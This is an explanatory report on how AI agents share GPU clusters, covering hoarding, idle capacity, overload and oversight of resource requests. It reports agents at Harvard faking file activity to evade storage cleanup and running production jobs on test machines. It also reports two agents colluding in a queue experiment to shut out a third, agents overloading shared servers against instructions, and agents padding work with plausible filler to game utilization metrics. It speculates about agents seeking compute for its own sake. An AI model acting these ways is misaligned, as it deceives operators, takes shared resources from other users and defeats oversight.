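Agents already work under the same rules as people on at least one large research cluster, Harvard University's, where they use people's accounts and the ordinary scheduler. Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, analyzed logs from that cluster from July 7 to August 1, 2026. Users who ran agents made up 19.5% of users but accounted for 55.8% of submitted jobs and 42.7% of GPU-hours. Those shares may include jobs that people submitted by hand, and heavy users may be more likely to adopt agents.

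Some of the agents' behavior resembles gaming. Clusters often delete files from temporary storage that nobody has used for a while. Agents at Harvard ran bursts of commands that updated file timestamps, which prevented this cleanup. This faked activity held disk space rather than GPUs. Agents also ran production work on machines meant for tests. The researchers inferred all this from logs of running programs, so some users may have told their agents to do it.

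Other agent behavior works against hoarding. Agents canceled 10.3% of their jobs, compared with 2.3% for people, and sometimes stopped a running job soon after reading its early output. Stopping a job early frees its GPUs sooner than if a person checked it the next morning, although the agent usually then submits a revised version.

Agents also adjust their requests quickly. After a job ran out of memory, they resubmitted it with the same memory request only 3% of the time, compared with 40% for people. This is sensible, but if requests rise after crashes and never come back down, padding will build up.

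However, an agent usually starts a new session without the memory of the last one. As a result, 57% of agent users who had failures had the same failure on at least two separate occasions. The lack of memory may also weaken one motive for hoarding, the memory of past shortages, unless someone has written a past shortage into the agent's instructions.

Zheng and colleagues report GPU utilization for agents' and people's jobs combined, so their study doesn't show which group leaves more capacity idle.

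### Idle GPUs that agents already hold

An agent with a deadline could benefit from spare GPUs as much as a team could, but agents sometimes leave useful capacity unused. In *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents trained a model that turns plain-language questions into database queries. One agent had 12 hours of GPU time for training, but it planned only 10 hours of experiments, finished them in under five and left the rest of its GPU time unused.

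The agents could have used the extra time, since only two of the eight main runs met all the customer's targets and all eight used the same training method without trying an alternative. The unused hours look more like bad planning than restraint, but there is no obvious reason to expect an agent that leaves GPU time unused to hoard more.

No published experiment seems to have let agents return idle GPUs and found that they kept them. The closest is *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents research questions and machines with four GPUs, or eight for one task. A simulator replaced the GPUs and replayed the timing and results of real training runs, which made it practical to run hundreds of experiments.

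Across 148 runs with eight models, 52% of the GPU time went to work needed for the answer, 22% went to unnecessary work, and 26% was idle. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 had to decide which of nine optimizers (methods for adjusting a model during training) to adopt. Within half an hour, it was clear that eight of them could not pass the test. A careful schedule would have taken four hours, but the agent trained all nine to the end, which took 19 hours. The language model cost about $2 to run, while the GPU time would have cost about $520 at cloud prices.

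The researchers kept only tasks on which agents wasted time, so these shares are not typical rates. They also don't show hoarding, because the GPUs stayed reserved until the agent answered and the agent never had to decide how many to keep.

Most of the idle time came from running jobs in a poor order. GPUs were rarely idle while a job was ready to start (only 5% of the time). More often, an agent started its longest job late, and the other GPUs ran out of work before that job finished. The researchers then wrote software that made the agent explain what each job was for and that started and stopped the jobs for the agent. Across five models, this removed over 80% of the extra time.

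With good tools, agents can keep GPU idle time very low. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents eight GPUs each for 104 hours to train a small language model. Their system ran jobs in the background and sent the agents each result as soon as it arrived. Pakhomov and colleagues report that GPUs sat idle waiting for an agent for less than 1% of the available GPU-hours, or at most 33 of 3,328. This is far below the idle share on Adobe's notebook platform.

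### Capacity that people set aside for agents

Agents can also hold idle capacity because of how people set up their working environments. An agent usually runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with fixed limits on processors and memory. *TenonAgent* (2026) points out that the sandbox keeps its allocation for the agent's entire task, even while the agent waits for replies from a language model on another computer.

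*AgentLens* (Hong, 2026) measured how long agents waited for the language model in ten agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools. All ten ran the same 11 coding tasks. Waiting took about 47% to 78% of the run time, depending on the framework. The agents used their own processors mainly in short bursts between the model's replies.

No fixed quota suits work that alternates between short bursts and long waits. Suppose an agent needs eight processor cores for 30 seconds and then waits 70 seconds for a reply. With a quota of eight cores, the cores are idle 70% of the time. With a quota of 2.4 cores, its average need, the 30-second burst would take 100 seconds. The operator could lend out the cores during the waits, but memory is harder to lend because agents keep data there between bursts.

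Hong measured CPUs and memory, not GPUs. An agent that kept a GPU between experiments could leave it idle in the same way. But if a person chose the quota, the idle capacity isn't evidence that the agent wanted it.

An agent loses nothing by leaving capacity idle unless someone builds a penalty into its task. Liu and colleagues added one by telling their agents to keep a running record and count idle gaps and failed attempts against the 12 hours. This is much easier than charging a human team for idle capacity, which requires a budget and someone to enforce it. The experiment doesn't show how well the penalty worked, because it included no comparison without the penalty.

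A team may also use its agents to hoard GPUs for ordinary human reasons. For example, if getting a GPU back takes two days, the team can tell its agents never to release one.

### Telling need from padding

Some agents may be easier to check than people, because overseers can compare many similar runs. *Justitia* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a given type of agent, such as one that summarizes long documents, needs a relatively stable amount of resources from run to run. The paper's scheduler predicts an agent's total resource use from its input, using a small model trained on 100 earlier runs of the same type.

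The cost is based on memory. As a language model writes, it keeps data in GPU memory for every token it has read or written. For a prompt of *p* tokens and an answer of *d* tokens, the memory used over the whole answer is approximately:

cost = *p* × *d* + *d*² ÷ 2

A 1,000-token prompt with a 200-token answer uses about 220,000 units. If most of an agent's runs used about that much, a request for a million units would stand out. An overseer rarely has 100 similar runs of a researcher's experiment to compare. However, Yang and colleagues use their predictions to order the queue, not to catch exaggerated requests.

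Other agents are less predictable. *Scepsy* (2026) examines a workflow in which one model writes the steps of several lines of reasoning and another checks them. The number of calls to the writing model varied about 30-fold between requests, so a request for ten times the usual amount of compute could be honest. The split of processing time between the two models was steadier, with the writing model taking between 40% and 88% and a median of 64%. An overseer could therefore question an unusual mix of resources with more confidence than a large total.

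Hong's results suggest comparing new runs with earlier ones that used the same framework, since the choice of framework explained about 53% of the variation in peak memory and the task only about 4%. But past use includes repeated failed attempts, so it doesn't reliably measure need. If earlier runs were wasteful, comparing new ones with them would make the waste look normal.

Usage data also can't show whether the work was worth doing. The agent that spent 19 hours testing optimizers kept its GPUs busy 93% of the time. Pakhomov and colleagues could identify the waste only because they had written the decision rule and already knew the results.

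An overseer can ask an agent to explain its request. *AgentCgroup* (2026) argues that agents, unlike ordinary programs, can understand and adapt their own use of resources, but the same ability could help an agent write a convincing case for GPUs it doesn't need. Strategy-proof sharing rules don't fully solve this problem, because their guarantees weaken once spare capacity has some value to the holder.

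### When agents ask for too much at once

Several experiments from 2026 tested what agents do when they share a limited resource. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, had five agents share a server with 20 units of computing power. The agents produced images, text, video, code and speech. In each of five rounds, every agent requested between 2 and 8 units. If the total exceeded 20, the server reduced everyone's share:

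received = requested × (20 ÷ total requested)²

If all five agents request 4 units, each gets 4, but if they all request 8, each gets only 2 and half the server's power goes to waste.

The researchers told agents to put their own quality first, to put avoiding overload first, or to pursue both goals with no ranking between them. The agents overloaded the server in all three cases, most severely when told to put their own quality first. Some kept their requests high and left it to the others to cut back.

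The formula itself rewards this. If four agents request 4 units and the fifth requests 8, the fifth gets about 5.6 and the others get 2.8 each. In any single round, requesting 8 gets an agent the most power whatever the others do. Agents that put their own quality first therefore had good reason to request too much. It is more worrying that agents told to put the server first still overloaded it. (Other scenarios in the paper used models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are well behind today's best.)

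In another of the paper's experiments, three agents, A, B and C, competed for one GPU. Each had a six-hour job followed by a four-hour job, and only 20 hours were available at a low price. An agent that finished a job could move one of the others to the front of the queue. A did this in four of six trials, always for C. When moving another agent up was free, A and C tended to help each other and use all 20 cheap hours, so B couldn't finish.

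A and C used every hour they took, even though their alliance looks like hoarding. An ordinary queue would have been less productive under the experiment's rules. All three agents would have finished the first job after 18 hours, but none could have finished the second in the two cheap hours left or afforded the higher price. The alliance was unfair to B, but it let A and C finish both jobs.

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) gave agents a simpler choice. In each round, three or four agents independently decided whether to request one unit from a supply of one or two. Across 43 runs, larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the supply 72.5% of the time, compared with 53.8% for smaller models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. The runs also differed in other ways, so model size may not explain the gap.

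Both groups did worse than a simple random rule. If three agents share one unit and each requests it at random a third of the time, they exceed the supply in 25.9% of rounds. If four agents share two units and each requests one half the time, they exceed it in 31.25% of rounds.

But agents following that rule hold back for the sake of the group, and the scoring gave them no reason to. An agent won a point if it requested a unit and there were enough for every request, or if it made no request and the others requested more than was available. Suppose three agents share one unit and each requests it half the time. Requesting wins if neither of the others does, and not requesting wins if both do, so each choice has a one-in-four chance of winning. No agent can do better by changing only its own behavior, yet together they request more than the one unit half the time.

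The scoring can therefore explain some of the overloads. Mori and Johnson also blame the agents' similar reasoning, since agents that draw the same conclusions from the same history tend to make requests at the same time.

Agents can also learn to hold back together. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents based on Gemini Pro bid for a divisible resource. Each agent paid its bid and received a proportional share. If two agents each value the whole resource at 2 and both bid 0.5, each gets half, worth 1, and nets 0.5 after paying its bid. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but nets 0.9.

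Agents that aimed to maximize their immediate profit settled on the higher, selfish bids. When the instructions explained the advantage of jointly bidding less, two agents learned to do so over repeated ten-round games. In larger groups, agents came close to the best joint result if they could see one another's bids, but not if they saw only the total.

The lower bids freed no capacity, because the agents always split the whole resource between them. This kind of cooperation could even be a problem for an operator. An internal price discourages hoarding only if it makes idle GPUs expensive, and agents that cooperate to keep bids low would make them cheap.

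### When agents leave capacity unused

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (November 2026) found nearly the opposite problem in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*. They gave 16 agents one job each to finish within four rounds. In each round, an agent could try server A, try server B or wait. B could complete two jobs per round. A was down for the first two rounds, then could complete six jobs per round. The status report lagged by two rounds, so in the last two rounds it still listed A as unavailable.

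The servers had enough capacity for all 16 jobs, but many agents never tried server A after it recovered. In one version of the test, agents based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna missed 61% of their deadlines. Adding 69 words explaining that server A could recover cut this to 7%. A reminder of similar length about the existing rules cut it only to 52%.

The researchers then set up a situation in which 12 agents had only ever used B, and A had just recovered. Without the explanation, agents based on Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 never chose A in 1,152 decisions. With the explanation and a more detailed status report, Haiku agents chose A 99% of the time and Luna agents 58%.

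Knowing that A worked led agents to overcrowd it. With nine jobs left and one round to go, the researchers showed the agents a record of a successful request to A. All nine Haiku agents then chose A, which completed six jobs while B sat idle. Sending seven jobs to A and two to B would have completed eight. Any one agent could have guaranteed that its job finished by switching to B, instead of taking a two-in-three chance at A. All five models in the study left some capacity unused after seeing a record like this.

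The researchers gave each agent a number without saying what it was for. Groups based on GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite completed more jobs when each agent had a different number than when all had the same number. Overall, the agents chose each server about as often as before, but fewer of them chose the same server at once.

These results matter for operators who lend out idle GPUs. If the list of free machines is out of date, agents may ignore a GPU that has just become available. If it is accurate, they may all try to use the same one.

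None of the sharing experiments tests hoarding. Requesting too much in one round can hurt everyone in that round, but an agent hoards only if it keeps capacity over time when others could use it more.

| Experiment | What each agent decides | Could it keep capacity it wasn't using? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared server, Huang and colleagues | How much to request | No, each round starts afresh |
| GPU queue, Huang and colleagues | Whom to move forward | No, the GPU runs one job at a time |
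| Limited supply, Mori and Johnson | Whether to request one unit | No, each round starts afresh |
| Bidding, Yao and colleagues | How much to bid | No, each round starts afresh |
| Two servers, Ezaki and colleagues | Which server to try | No, each agent has one job |
| Research tasks, Pakhomov and colleagues | Which jobs to run, and when | Yes, but it had no way to return it early |

A proper test would let agents hold GPUs across several rounds, return them at any time, and request them again later. It would also vary how long agents had to wait to get a GPU back. If agents kept more idle GPUs when the wait was longer, they would be responding to the same incentive as people.

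### How agents differ from people

An agent can release a GPU seconds after finishing with it, at any hour, and has no budget of its own to protect next year. But if the queue to get the GPU back is two days long, an agent has to wait as long as a team would, so the reservation model described earlier applies equally to both. The team that owns the agent may also fear losing its quota, and could tell the agent to keep its GPUs busy.

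Copies of the same agent may also make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 10% chance of needing an extra GPU in a given hour. If their needs are independent, they require ten extra GPUs on average, and a shared reserve of 20 will nearly always be enough. If they all react to the same event, they need no extra GPUs in 90% of hours and 100 in the rest.

Real agents sometimes repeat one another's choices. In an early test by Pakhomov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to run 14 jobs of different lengths on four GPUs. In all eight runs without help, it divided the jobs among the GPUs in the order they were listed and took 1.45 times as long as the best schedule. The four agents that Zhou and colleagues studied all started building on the same public data within an hour, although they could also read each other's notes.

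People also can't review requests as fast as agents can make them. People and agents together submitted about 7.1 million jobs to Harvard's cluster in 26 days, or about 190 a minute. The agents issued commands about 21 times as fast as people did. Only software can check every request, though a committee can still decide how much capacity a team deserves.

Agents can produce filler that is hard to distinguish from useful work. An operator can find a pointless loop by inspecting the job, but an agent could instead run an extra experiment with real results and a plausible purpose.

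Pakhomov and colleagues told agents based on Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 to keep every GPU busy until all the runs were finished. The share of GPU time that was idle while a job was ready to start fell from 5.9% to 0.5%, but the share spent on unneeded work rose from 21.3% to 26.3%. These agents were following instructions, not deceiving anyone, but a cluster that penalized idle GPUs could get the same result while its utilization figures improved. Filler also seems cheap to write, since one run used about $2 of language-model time to fill $520 of GPU time.

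### Why an agent might hold too much

An agent that requests eight GPUs for a job that uses two might have learned to do so from its incentives, copied the number from a person, or wanted the GPUs for their own sake. The human record is much more informative about the first two explanations than about the third.

If an agent's training or instructions reward it for finishing on time and it isn't charged for idle GPUs, the extra six reduce its risk of finishing late at no charge. Teams on shared clusters often face the same incentives, so their behavior is a reasonable guide to how agents will act. The same remedies should also work, with the agent requesting fewer GPUs if it has to pay for idle ones or can quickly get back those it releases. The experiment with the shared server suggests that agents respond to what they are told to value, though not enough to prevent overloads.

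An agent could also copy padding even if it has no reason to want spare capacity, as people do when they reuse a template. At Harvard, Zheng and colleagues counted 88,588 jobs that used the same scripts as other users' jobs. An agent that finds such a script in a project folder may keep the script's request for eight GPUs because nothing suggests that the number is wrong. Charging for idle GPUs wouldn't help if the agent never saw the charge, but correcting the script probably would. The human record shows how much padding there is for agents to copy.

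The human record is little evidence of whether AI agents will seek compute as an aim in itself. People mostly kept GPUs for practical reasons that a better system could remove, such as a long queue. An agent that wanted compute for its own sake might keep eight idle GPUs even with a corrected script, a charge for idle time and instant access to replacements. It might also ask for more after finishing its task.

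The available tests show no sign that agents try to hoard compute, but they weren't designed to look for it. The agent given 12 hours of GPU time used less than half of it. Pakhomov and colleagues also mention an earlier benchmark in which researchers found no attempt by agents to use an extra GPU in the logs they inspected. These agents had short assignments and nothing to gain by keeping compute afterward. An agent with a long-running goal and control over its own reservations could behave differently, and studying how people share clusters won't show whether it would.
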